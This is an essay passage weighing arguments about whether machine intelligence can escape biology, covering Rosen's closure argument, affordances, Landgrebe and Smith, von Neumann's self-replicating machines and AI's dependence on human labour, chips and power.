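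This test has a considerable advantage over Jaeger's approach because researchers can apply it without first deciding whether a machine is alive. The evidence that intelligence can exist in many materials is weaker. Pezzulo and Levin point out that an egg becomes a person gradually, with no moment at which chemistry turns into mind. But an egg is already a living cell, so its development doesn't cross Jaeger's line between living and nonliving things. Nearly all their best examples are also living tissue, and sorting algorithms are very different from living animals such as newts.

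Pezzulo and Levin also agree with Jaeger about present AI more than their definitions suggest. They describe organisms as self-producing and "natural born autonomous", and say that AI still largely lacks the ability to set its own goals and keep learning from its own experience. People choose most of its data and tasks. But Jaeger sees a difference in kind that more computing can't remove, while Pezzulo and Levin see design principles that engineers could copy. They think newer methods, in which systems learn by acting and organise more of their own work, have begun to close the gap.

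### Consciousness is a separate question

Jaeger's argument appeals partly because of the feeling that things can matter only to a being that has experiences. He doesn't rely on this feeling, since he thinks food matters to a bacterium, even though he doesn't credit it with a mind. Anil Seth does connect life with experience. He argues that the brain's most basic job is to predict and regulate the state of the body, and that emotions and the sense of being a self grow out of this regulation. Because the regulation goes all the way down to cells that must keep themselves alive, he suspects that consciousness depends on life and that computation alone won't produce it. He presents this view as plausible but not proven.

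Functionalists hold that mental states depend on what a system's parts do, not on what they are made of. Chalmers has defended this view of consciousness with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that affect their neighbours in exactly the same way. The person's behaviour never changes. If experience disappeared, it would have to vanish when a single neuron was replaced, or fade while the person kept insisting that colours looked as bright as ever. Chalmers finds both possibilities hard to believe and concludes that the experience would remain. Seth answers that no chip could do everything a neuron does, because a neuron is a living cell with its own metabolism.

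The dispute could affect how people ought to treat machines, but it doesn't settle what machines can do. On Seth's view, an unconscious system can be highly intelligent, and Chalmers assumes in his argument that the chips reproduce the behaviour.

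## Whether living intelligence is beyond computation

Some theorists deny, for reasons unrelated to experience, that any computer could reproduce the behaviour of a whole organism. The mathematical biologist Robert Rosen thought that no program could reproduce the circular way in which organisms make themselves. Others argue that programs can't find new uses for things, or that nobody will ever have the mathematics to build a mind. Any of these arguments would weaken Price's prediction if it applied to the abilities that let people control their surroundings.

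### Rosen's closed loop

Rosen worked on the problem from the 1950s until his death in 1998. He started from two ways of explaining why something exists, which he named using Aristotle's terms. If a process *f* turns a material *A* into a product *B*, then *A* is the material cause of *B* and *f* is its efficient cause. A physicist asked why *f* happens can only answer that it is a law of nature, but a biologist can say more, because a cell makes the enzymes that its reactions depend on.

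Rosen drew this as a diagram with three steps, which Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, write as equations:

- Metabolism turns food into the cell's network of chemicals: *B* = *f*(*A*).
- Repair uses that network to replace the worn-out machinery of metabolism: *f* = Φ(*B*).
- Replication replaces the machinery of repair: Φ = *B*(*f*).

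Replication has to avoid an endless regress, because whatever replaces the repair machinery will also wear out and need something else to replace it. Rosen stopped the regress by having *B*, which metabolism already produces, replace the repair machinery. The organism then produces every component that makes something inside it. Rosen called such a system "closed to efficient causation" and thought this closure was what made a thing alive.

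*A Simple Self-Maintaining Metabolic System* gives a chemical version. Two ingredients, S and T, combine into ST in a reaction catalyzed by STU. STU breaks down, so a second reaction replaces it by combining ST with a third ingredient, U. That reaction needs another catalyst, SU, which the system makes from S and U. Because STU also catalyzes the production of SU, the system needs no catalyst from outside.

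Rosen's case against computers runs roughly as follows:

1. An organism is closed to efficient causation.
2. If a computer can simulate a system, the system's elements can be separated, so that each appearance of an element is a distinct state.
3. In a closed loop the same element is both a product and a maker. Separating the two roles creates a new maker that needs its own maker, and so on for ever.
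4. A simulation has to finish in a finite number of steps.
5. So no computer can simulate an organism.

Cárdenas, Letelier and colleagues (2010), in *Closure to Efficient Causation, Computability and Artificial Life*, call it uncontroversial that organisms make their own catalysts and say that the argument has been about Rosen's conclusion. *An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity* (2017) finds that the replication step has to be an extra assumption and doesn't follow from the rest of the diagram, as Rosen thought it did. That matters little if real cells satisfy the assumption. *Integral Biomathics* reports a more damaging criticism, that the "machines" in Rosen's proof don't realistically represent what artificial-life programs do. Rosen's former student Aloisius Louie rejected such criticisms as wrong and irrelevant.

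### A program that closes the loop

Mossio, Longo and Stewart broke the deadlock by constructing what Rosen had said was impossible. They used the lambda calculus, Alonzo Church's 1930s notation for functions, which can express anything a Turing machine can compute. In it, the same expression can act as a function in one place and as an input in another, as *B* must.

Putting Φ = *B*(*f*) into the repair equation gives *f* = (*B*(*f*))(*B*). Replacing *B* with *f*(*A*) then gives

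*f* = ((*f*(*A*))(*f*))(*f*(*A*)).

Now *f* appears on both sides. That looks like a vicious circle, but so does *x* = 1 + *x*/2, which has the solution *x* = 2. The lambda calculus has an operator, Y, that solves circular equations of this kind, because for any rule *G* it produces something that *G* leaves unchanged:

Y(*G*) = *G*(Y(*G*)).

If *G* is the rule that turns any *x* into ((*x*(*A*))(*x*))(*x*(*A*)), then *f* = Y(*G*) satisfies the equation, and *B* and Φ follow from it. Mossio and colleagues describe the result as a program that outputs a second program, which outputs a third, which outputs the first again. Programmers build such loops for fun, including one that passes through more than a hundred programming languages before returning to the first program.

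Rosen's proof that this can't exist may rest on too strict a standard. He counted a process as simulable only if a Turing machine could work out the result and halt, whereas a loop like this one runs for ever. His proof might be correct by that standard, but a computer's operating system isn't supposed to halt either, and nobody considers it beyond computation.

Some of Rosen's defenders argued instead that the loop is "impredicative", meaning it defines something by reference to a collection that includes the thing itself, as "the tallest person in the room" does. Mossio and colleagues answer that Rosen's equations are circular without being impredicative, and that logicians have computable systems full of impredicative definitions. Two of the defenders, Anthony Chemero and Michael Turvey, accepted in 2008 that being impredicative doesn't make something non-computable.

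This construction seems to refute the claim that closure alone makes a system non-computable. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025), which is sympathetic to Rosen's ideas about self-reference, accepts that the equations have a solution in the lambda calculus. The opposite result would have been strange because, as Gatherer and Galpin (2013) point out in *Rosen's (M,R) system in process algebra*, if living cells contain loops like Rosen's and those loops are non-computable, many of the networks that biologists simulate are non-computable too.

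Mossio and colleagues don't claim to have put life in a computer. Their solution has the right logical structure but no recognisable metabolism. They think a complete model of a living cell might be non-computable for other reasons, such as the turbulence of its contents, though they acknowledge that nobody has a formal argument for this. Like Rosen and Jaeger, they accept that a computer doesn't make its own hardware.

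Rosen's argument also makes assumptions that some of its admirers, those who think living matter is special, can hardly accept. Korbak (2023), in *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science*, observes that it treats organisms as unchanging over time and independent of their material. *Naturalizing relevance realization* partly addresses this with a model in which the loop stays closed while the form of its parts keeps changing, and argues that thinking isn't computation. But a program can also rewrite its parts while it runs, so change alone doesn't make the model uncomputable.

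Bishop and Nasuto (2026) give the most recent defence in *From Maps to Metabolism*. They rely on later proofs by Louie that closure is all or nothing, so adding mechanical parts one by one never produces it. They compare this to drawing a curve with straight lines. Shorter lines follow the curve as closely as anyone likes, but the curve never becomes straight. Their subject is consciousness, for which they think an approximation is not enough. For intelligence in Price's sense, the comparison weakens their case, because an engineer who can get as close as anyone likes has no reason to want more.

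### New uses for a screwdriver

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, give up the strongest reading of Rosen. They concede that a program can model his diagram, and perhaps most of what an organism does. What they keep is the claim that some behaviour will always fall outside any given model. Someone can extend the model to cover it, but then something else will fall outside the larger model. They compare this to Kurt Gödel's proof that the rules of arithmetic leave out some truths about numbers, and they acknowledge that mathematicians rarely run into those truths in practice. So the gap matters to Price's prediction only if it contains something important. They think it contains the ability to improvise:

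1. General intelligence requires finding new uses for things.
2. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, or deduce one use from another.
3. A program works with the objects, properties and actions that its design defines. It can combine them in new ways but can't add to them.
4. So no program can find truly new uses, and no program can have general intelligence.

A screwdriver can drive screws, open paint cans, wedge doors and scrape putty off windows. Each use depends on a different property. Opening a can takes a stiff shaft, wedging a door takes a handle of the right thickness, and scraping takes a thin edge. The screwdriver can also be tied to a string as a plumb line, for which only its weight matters. Someone who knew only that it made a good doorstop couldn't work out that it would remove putty. Its uses also depend on who is holding it and why, which is what the psychologist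 James Gibson meant when he called such opportunities "affordances".

Roli and colleagues then imagine a robot that has to open a coconut and has only an engine block, which it has been using as a paperweight. Moving at random, the robot might bump into the block and register that the block is hard and sharp and has moved to the left. How would it know that the hardness matters and the movement doesn't? If the task takes several steps and none brings visible progress, the robot can't tell that it is getting closer and succeeds only by luck.

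Roli and colleagues are right that nobody can list all the uses of a screwdriver, but it doesn't follow that a program can't find them. For example, no program can list every program that runs forever, but a program can easily identify many of them. A robot can also reason from an object's properties, as people usually do, without having to deduce one use from another. Roli and colleagues accept that a program could work out how to open the coconut if it knew that the block had hard corners, that coconuts break, and that hitting a breakable thing on a hard corner breaks it. They object that a programmer would have had to supply those facts, which was still a natural way to think about planning software in 2022.

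### Does a learning machine work in a fixed space?

In one sense, a language model's possibilities are fixed in advance, because every text it could write is a combination of words from a fixed vocabulary. But with 50,000 words there are about 10⁹⁴ possible strings of twenty words, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. These strings include a description of almost any use for a screwdriver that someone could explain in a sentence. People work within fixed limits of the same kind. Human eyes have three types of colour receptor, and English has 26 letters, but these limits don't prevent English speakers from having new ideas.

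The argument therefore needs a stronger premise, that a program's concepts are fixed and not just its symbols. Roli and colleagues say this is true even in machine learning, because designers choose the training data and the measure of success. But evolution shaped people's senses and basic rewards in much the same way, without giving them a list of concepts.

Researchers no longer have to supply machines with such a list either. In earlier experiments on affordances, people wrote programs by hand to specify when an action would achieve its purpose. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) uses a language model to determine this instead. The model can identify that a robot can pick up a block next to its hand but not one across the room, because it was trained on a vast amount of human writing.

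That may be recall rather than discovery. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) notes that language models learn what things are for mostly from what people have written, and it leaves open what is meaningful to a model. *Reasoning about Affordances* (2025) tried to separate recall from discovery by giving people and models new problems in which they had to choose a substitute for a missing tool. Someone who has to hammer in a nail without a hammer might wrongly choose a screwdriver, which belongs in the same toolbox but is no use for the job. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, did about as well as the human participants when it reasoned step by step. This suggests that the model did more than recall memorised pairs of tools and tasks, but the evidence is modest because the experimenters had already put a suitable object among the options.

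A machine that acts in the physical world has a further source of novelty, because the world contains things its programmers never thought of. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell of the University of Sussex described an example in 2002. Their computer used an evolutionary search to set the switches on a circuit board, rewarding circuits whose output oscillated. Some of the successful circuits turned out to be radio receivers that used the board's wiring as an aerial to pick up signals from nearby computers.

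Nothing in the program represented radio waves. It had a fixed set of possible switch settings, but what each setting did depended on physics, and the search found a use for the wiring that nobody had listed. This is very close to what Roli and colleagues say an algorithm can't do. They could correctly reply that Bird and Layzell chose the goal, but it's possible to find a new use for a tool while serving someone else's goal, as a person does when they first use a screwdriver to open a paint can for a neighbour.

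The coconut robot's problem is also easier for a machine that has learned from people. It can guess that it needs something hard, look for hard objects, and test them one after another. Like a person, it would struggle with a problem unlike anything in its experience.

Roli and colleagues also argue that AI systems are not agents because their outputs depend entirely on their inputs and never on the history of their internal organisation. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* replied that language models have gigabytes of such history in their weights, and more in the text they are working on. That answers the point about memory, but Roli and colleagues' main objection is that a model has no body it must keep alive.

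Andrea Roli and Stuart Kauffman returned to the subject in July 2026 with a co-author, Succi, in *Artificial intelligence* (Roli, Succi and Kauffman, 2026). They acknowledge that language models produce impressive and sometimes surprising work. They hold that this work is unpredictable but not "unprestatable", meaning that nobody can foresee which possibility a model will produce, but the range of possibilities is fixed. In their view, evolution and human art change that range.

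Two months later OpenAI published its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which poses a problem for the 2022 argument by Roli and colleagues. They used mathematical discovery as a leading example of what algorithms can't do. They quoted Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's last theorem, on stumbling around in a dark room until he found the light switch, and concluded that such insights are not algorithmic. They can still say that OpenAI's system only combined existing ideas, however cleverly. But if combining ideas is enough to produce such a proof, it may also be enough for a great deal of improvisation.

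### A brain that nobody can model

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith start from physics and not from the nature of life. Their argument in Landgrebe and Smith (2025), *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, the second edition of a book from 2022, has these steps:

1. Human intelligence is an ability of the brain and nervous system, which form a complex system.
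2. Nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that would let it run in a computer.
3. A computer can do only what a mathematical model tells it to do.
4. So no computer will ever equal human intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" in a stricter sense than "complicated". A complex system takes in energy, changes its own make-up over time, and behaves differently in different surroundings, so no fixed set of variables describes it for long. An airliner is complicated but not complex, and its designers can write down how it works. Landgrebe and Smith think nobody will be able to do this for a parrot.

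*There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2019) made an earlier version of the argument, based on conversation. It argued that nobody can have a mathematical model of human dialogue, so no program can reproduce it, and that there can be no general intelligence without it. Chatbots have since learned to discuss almost any subject. Landgrebe and Smith don't accept that this is real conversation, but the way chatbots were built exposes a weakness in the argument. Engineers trained networks on examples without writing down a theory of dialogue, and the networks acquired enough of the patterns to be useful.

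In their latest statement, *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) explain why they think training can't fully reproduce living intelligence. Their argument depends on ergodicity. In an ergodic process, the average for one individual over a long time matches the average over many individuals at one time, so past data are a good guide. They illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble in which each coin toss multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average of the two is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large crowd of players grows by 5% a round. But one win and one loss together multiply a player's money by 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, players who began with $100 have more than $13,000 on average, while the typical player has about 50 cents.

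They also argue that machine learning guarantees good results only if a system meets the same kinds of situation in use as it did in training. Human life is non-ergodic and keeps producing new kinds of situation, so the guarantee never holds. This is correct, but it doesn't prove that such systems will fail. People also have no such guarantee, since they learn from the past.

### Predicting a brain and equalling one

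Landgrebe and Smith are strict materialists, and they concede more than Rosen did. They say that nobody will ever know all the equations governing a brain and its exact starting state, because a brain contains roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings. They don't claim that its behaviour would be non-computable if someone did know them.

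This is a very strong argument against predicting a particular brain. Small errors in a model of a complex system tend to grow, which is why weather forecasts for a particular day are nearly useless more than about two weeks ahead. Landgrebe and Smith (2023) use the same comparison in *Why machines do not understand*, saying that a machine can emulate a mind only as partially as a forecast emulates the weather. But a weather model that has diverged from the real weather, even one run for a year, still generates storms and dry spells of the usual kinds, only on the wrong days. Similarly, an emulated brain might have different thoughts from the original within seconds and still be just as intelligent.

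The gamble illustrates the same point about dealing with the world. A player who stakes only a quarter of her money on each toss multiplies it by 1.125 when she wins and by 0.9 when she loses. A win and a loss together now multiply her money by 1.0125, so she gains about 0.6% in a typical round, and after 100 rounds her $100 has typically become about $186. She still can't predict a single toss, and the process is still non-ergodic, but she has found a way to do well in it. Landgrebe and Smith warn that real complex systems lack the gamble's fixed odds. That makes the problem harder for people as well as machines.

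Landgrebe and Smith object to emulation on the grounds that even an exact simulation of one brain would only reproduce one path through a non-ergodic world, and would inherit the difficulty of forecasting that world. But a living person also follows only one path through such a world and has the same difficulty. Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence by the brain's ability to respond suitably to new situations without preparation, and an exact simulation would inherit that ability too.

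They also deny that they demand a perfect copy, and say that nobody knows how to reproduce even a parrot's intelligence at any level of exactness. This version of their argument is stronger because it no longer depends on tracking every particle. But it still assumes that building something as able as a brain requires a model of a brain. The evolved radio receivers suggest otherwise, since nobody had modelled them before they worked.

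Landgrebe and Smith respond to the recent progress of AI mostly by criticising the tests. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on a widely used version of SWE-bench, the set of software problems on which the Darwin Gödel Machine had improved itself. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. They also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Memorised solutions make a model's score too high, but many of the flawed tests rejected correct work, which makes the score too low.

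On SWE-bench Pro, a newer set that includes code the public can't see, leading models at first scored about 23%, compared with more than 70% on the older one. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the new problems are also longer and harder, that models keep improving on tests that are difficult to memorise, and that bad tests don't prove there is anything machines can't do.

Landgrebe and Smith's paper appeared a month after the Navier–Stokes proof and doesn't discuss it. Memorised answers can't explain the proof, but they could reply that mathematics follows fixed rules, so it is the kind of thing they have always expected machines to handle. Epoch AI's trials on its own research work are a fairer test. Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail to cope when evaluators keep replacing their tests with new material. The rapid improvement in Epoch's trials doesn't support a fixed barrier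 of that kind, but the trials are far too narrow to rule one out.

### A simulated storm and a simulated chess player

John Searle remarked that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody drenched. Bishop and Nasuto turn this into a general test of whether a system is the process in question or only represents it. Adding detail doesn't change the result, because even a perfect simulation only represents the storm.

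Whether this matters depends on what the process is for. A program that simulates a chess player really wins games, because a move is information and works equally well whatever produces it. Controlling an environment also depends partly on information. A plan for a power station is equally good whether a simulated or a living engineer writes it. Building the station takes physical force, which a simulation can't supply by itself but can direct through motors.

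Searle also discussed this case, and argued that giving a computer a camera and limbs would add nothing to its understanding, since the program would still only shuffle symbols. Bishop and Nasuto agree, and add that whether a voltage counts as a 1 or a 0 depends on an observer. The neuroscientist Ryota Kanai has answered that "A map needs a mapmaker. A mechanism does not." The voltage turns the motor whatever anyone calls it. Bishop and Nasuto reply that this still doesn't make the machine conscious, but they allow that it could behave exactly like a real agent. So simulating experience may well not produce it, just as simulating digestion doesn't digest anything, but this doesn't count against the claim that intelligence can escape the constraints of biology.

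The claim that life is not computable could show that intelligence cannot escape biology, but only with two further claims: that controlling an environment depends on the non-computable part of life, and that engineers cannot build that part into a device. Rosen's argument includes neither claim. Roli and colleagues argue that control depends on improvisation, but they expressly leave open that engineers might build robots from living cells, a prospect they find worrying. Such a robot would be made of biological material, but its makers could choose its size, food supply and design. It would escape most of the limits on Price's list, even if no computer matched a brain.

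The remaining claim is that nobody can simulate a living mind in practice. This claim is potentially the most serious threat to Price, because he predicted what people will achieve within two centuries, and a practical obstacle could prevent that even if nothing in logic or physics does. But the claim would rule out only emulation, which is one route to machines as able as people. To rule out the others, it would have to cover everything that engineers might build, including systems that work nothing like a brain. Landgrebe and Smith's reasons concern models of brains, and today's most capable systems don't contain such a model.

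## What machines still need from people

Even AI systems that work nothing like a brain contain much that human brains produced. Language models learned from books, web pages and computer code that people wrote. People also set most of their tasks, make their chips, generate their electricity, replace their broken parts and pay to run them. Some critics conclude that machine intelligence is still tied to biology, because evolved creatures maintain it.

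This conclusion treats two kinds of dependence as one. A surgeon can keep operating after her teachers have died, but she can't last ten minutes without oxygen. Similarly, a model mostly doesn't need its training data after training, because it keeps what it has learned, but it needs electricity whenever it runs.

### Human records

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) think that AI models depend on human records much more deeply than a pupil depends on a teacher. They see a large model as a way for people to use what other people know, like writing, print, libraries and markets, rather than as an intelligent agent or an early version of one. A market price condenses the knowledge and wishes of thousands of buyers and sellers into one number. A language model similarly condenses a vast body of writing into patterns that it can recombine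 on request, so someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is drawing on what thousands of earlier job applicants wrote. Shalizi (2025), a co-author of the paper, calls language models "a new form of information retrieval".

People contribute more than text. Tens of thousands of workers rate models' answers, and users need their own knowledge and ingenuity to get good work out of the models. Farrell and colleagues add that imitation is useful only if somebody innovates, which takes creatures that can act on a changing world, revise their beliefs and set new goals. They see no reason in principle why a machine couldn't do this one day, since brains do, but they deny that larger versions of today's models will. *AI as Social Technology*, a 2026 restatement of the argument, calls it a category error to treat large models as "self-motivated agents in the making".

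This account works well for a model trained only on text, but less well for machines that learn from results. In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules alone, starting with random moves. It searched several moves ahead and usually found a better move than its neural network's first guess. The network was then trained to predict the search's choices and the winner of each game. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had been trained on human games and had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

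Go is a closed world with a certain verdict at the end. Mathematics and programming come close to that, because a computer can check many answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model, R1-Zero, that learned to reason without any worked examples. It wrote a group of answers to each problem, and a simple program gave each answer a reward *r* of 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. Training then strengthened or weakened each answer in proportion to

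(*r* − *m*)/*s*,

where *m* is the group's average reward and *s* its standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are right, *m* is 0.25 and *s* is 0.43, so each right answer counts for +1.7 and each wrong one for −0.6. The model's score on an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%.

The same formula shows why human writing still mattered. If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. A network with random weights would almost never write a correct solution, so it would never start to improve. R1-Zero could start because its underlying model had already been trained on an enormous amount of human text. Later in 2025, researchers at Tsinghua University and elsewhere had a model generate its own programming problems and check the answers by running the code. This removed the need for problems written by people, but their model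 had also been trained on human text first.

People's writing gets a model to sometimes succeed, and after that it can improve on its own results wherever something can check them. Farrell and colleagues allow that models might find connections nobody has noticed, which partly accounts for OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. Their account remains more convincing for subjects without a checker, such as history or management, where people still set the standard for a good answer.

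### Research on AI itself

AI research matters more than other work here, because machines that could do it alone would no longer need people to design them. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, an unusual look at how far machines have come in this work. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR judged the past year to have brought as much progress on benchmarks as the two years from October 2023.

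*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that help from AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

The doubling is a rough figure. Lorica gives a range from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and the estimate is only 1.4-fold if models from other companies are included. The tasks are mostly ones that a computer or another model can grade, so progress on messier work may have sped up less. Anthropic may also have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gain look larger. METR found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the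 analysis of bottlenecks. It also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Outsiders can therefore partly check the speed-up, but they can't check METR's finding about bottlenecks.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of progress takes much more than twice the research labour. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year. To raise the total from two units to four while compute still contributes one, better methods have to contribute three. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If these matter equally and the compute grows no faster than before, the speed of discovery rises only with the square root of labour, so tripling the speed takes nine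 times as much labour. Cotra estimates that doubling the pace of progress requires four to nine times the labour, and perhaps ten by now, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff, asked informally, estimated their own speed-up at about 12-fold.

Another estimate is based on the amount of code Anthropic's staff merged, which was eight times as much per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Kwa (2026), also of METR, calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree, and the assumption about quality is a large one.

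AI could make researchers ten times as productive and still depend completely on them. If it did nine-tenths of a researcher's work instantly and none of the last tenth, the researcher would get ten times as much done, but nothing would get done without the researcher. Anthropic seems to be in roughly this position. Chan and Huamani quote METR's view that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, though the company's researchers described signs that it soon might. The speed-up can go far beyond tenfold only if the human share shrinks further, so later estimates of the speed-up will also be evidence of how much of the work still needs a person.

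### Chips, power, repair and money

Machines depend on people much more for their hardware. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print their finest patterns. Each of those machines has more than 100,000 parts. Making a chip takes months and hundreds of steps.

In chip factories, automated vehicles already carry silicon wafers between machines, and people mostly install, adjust and repair the equipment. AI has also begun to help with chip design. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, its system for improving programs, had simplified a circuit in one of Google's upcoming AI chips. Design is easier to automate than manufacturing because a computer can test a circuit in simulation.

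The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total, and expected their consumption to more than double by 2030. Software balances much of the load on a modern grid, but people still build the power stations and repair the lines.

Meta reported in 2024 that training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours, mostly because of faulty hardware. Software handled nearly all of the interruptions, and engineers had to step in significantly only three times. The software could move work away from a broken chip, but it couldn't physically replace the chip.

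All of this costs money, which so far comes from investors and customers. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. Companies use this revenue to buy more compute, which helps them make better models and earn more revenue. But people own the companies and decide how to spend the money.

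In 2025, Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its office for about a month to test how well a model could earn money. Claude found suppliers, set prices and answered customers, but it sold metal cubes at a loss and finished with less money than it started with. Newer models did better in a second trial later that year, but people stocked the shelves in both trials.

### A machine that builds itself

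In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out what a machine would need in order to reproduce. His design has four parts:

| Part | What it does | Rough equivalent in a cell | Nearest equivalent in the AI industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructor (A) | Builds whatever machine a description specifies | Ribosomes and enzymes | Factories and the people who work in them |
| Copier (B) | Duplicates a description without interpreting it | The enzymes that copy DNA | Any computer |
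| Controller (C) | Starts the other two and joins their results | The system that regulates cell division | Managers, with some software |
| Description | Specifies A, B and C | DNA | Design files, manuals and the unwritten skill of staff |

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a process in which the controller first has the copier duplicate the description. The controller then has the constructor read the description and build a second constructor, copier and controller. Finally, it attaches the duplicate description to the new machine, which can then repeat the process.

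Using the description twice solves an old puzzle. A machine that carried a complete plan of itself would seem to need a plan that included a plan of the plan, and so on forever. Von Neumann's description covers only A, B and C. The machine can copy the description without having a plan of it, as a clerk can copy a letter in a language he can't read.

*Von Neumann and Natural Selection* reports that von Neumann thought self-replication by itself was trivial, since crystals replicate without becoming more complex. In his machine, offspring inherit any change to the description, build according to the changed version, and pass it on. This allows inherited variation, which evolution needs. He published the idea before anyone knew the structure of DNA, and cells turned out to use their genes in the same two ways, as instructions for building and as information to copy.

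Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine takes its parts from a stockroom, so his result is more limited than it might seem. *From Idea to Reality* quotes him as saying that one must use common sense and choose parts "neither too large nor too small". If the parts are whole robots, the machine can reproduce by switching one on. If they are atoms, the machine has to contain a mining and chemical industry. In *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, Pesavento (1995) describes a second version that occupies a grid of cells and builds by changing the states of blank ones, so it does not have to obtain raw material. Von Neumann showed that no logical obstacle prevents a machine from reproducing, but he did not work out how it would get its parts.

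Engineers have since built several machines that depend on a ready supply of parts. In 2008 a 3D printer called RepRap printed the plastic parts for a copy of itself, but people bought the motors and electronics and assembled it. The Japanese company Fanuc has used robots to build robots for more than twenty years and can leave some production unattended for weeks. In 2025 the robotics company Figure reported that its humanoid robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory. The work was useful, but it was a single task in a place that people had arranged for it.

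A factory that makes most of its own parts still isn't independent. A 1980 NASA study outlined a factory on the Moon that would make at least 90% of its own mass and import the rest, including its microelectronics. A factory that makes 90% of itself can build 10 tonnes of machinery from every tonne of imports, and one that makes 96% can build 25 tonnes, but neither can build anything without imports. Microelectronics, which AI needs most, are the hardest part to make on site in NASA's plan and probably in any other.

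Written descriptions of how to make chips are incomplete too. When TSMC opened a plant in Arizona, it brought in experienced workers from Taiwan, although it had built many such plants before. Technicians learn part of how to run a chip factory only through practice. Robots might learn it the same way, as AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing millions of games against itself in three days, but practice in a real factory is much slower, and a robot can break things while it learns.

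This dependence on people does not look permanent. Bacteria make all their own parts, so a closed loop is physically possible, and Price allowed up to two centuries for his prediction to come true. A stronger reason to expect a long delay is that nobody needs to close the loop. Buying a part from a specialist usually costs less than learning to make it, which is why no country makes an advanced chip entirely by itself.

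### People as parts of the loop

In September 2025, the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggested in PNAS that humans and AI could become a single evolutionary individual, a unit on which natural selection acts as a whole. They compare this to the origin of the complex cell, which arose when two ancient microbes joined and gradually lost the ability to live apart. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) describes one possible future in which people would provide reproduction and energy and AI would be the information centre. Rainey and Hochberg see early signs of this merger in AI's influence on whom people marry, what jobs they get and how they remember things.

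People and AI systems that work closely together would form individuals in this sense only if the pairs themselves met Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Rainey's earlier paper, *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, describes an experiment that shows how a rule imposed from outside can make groups meet these conditions. Researchers filled 60 small wells with an even mixture of two strains of a bacterium, identical except that one glowed red and the other green. Every two days they chose 30 wells, moved a sample from each into two fresh wells, and discarded the rest. When they chose at random, the green cells, which grow faster, had taken over every well after 35 rounds. Both strains survived when the researchers instead chose the wells closest to an even mixture, which look yellow, because selection among the wells overcame the green cells' advantage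 within them.

The human version of the rule might be a law requiring every child to receive a device loaded with what the parents' devices have learned. The AI wouldn't have to enter anyone's genes. At first only the device would be completely dependent on its partner, but Rainey expects selection on the pair to make the dependence mutual.

Human generations are long, which is a problem for this version. Price's prediction covers two centuries, or about seven generations. If 1% of families had a kind of device that gave them 10% more children than other families, about 2% would have it after seven generations. By then engineers would have replaced the technology many times, leaving almost nothing of the first device to inherit.

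In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) asks how something that a lineage makes for itself could become an inherited part of it. Tools and language have changed human evolution without becoming inherited parts of the human lineage. At the other extreme, some cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish began as an animal's own cells and now spread from one animal to another as separate lineages. AI could follow any of three routes. It might persist without reproducing and affect which people do well, without forming a new individual. It might reproduce separately and enter a partnership with people, or it might pass from parents to children as the device does.

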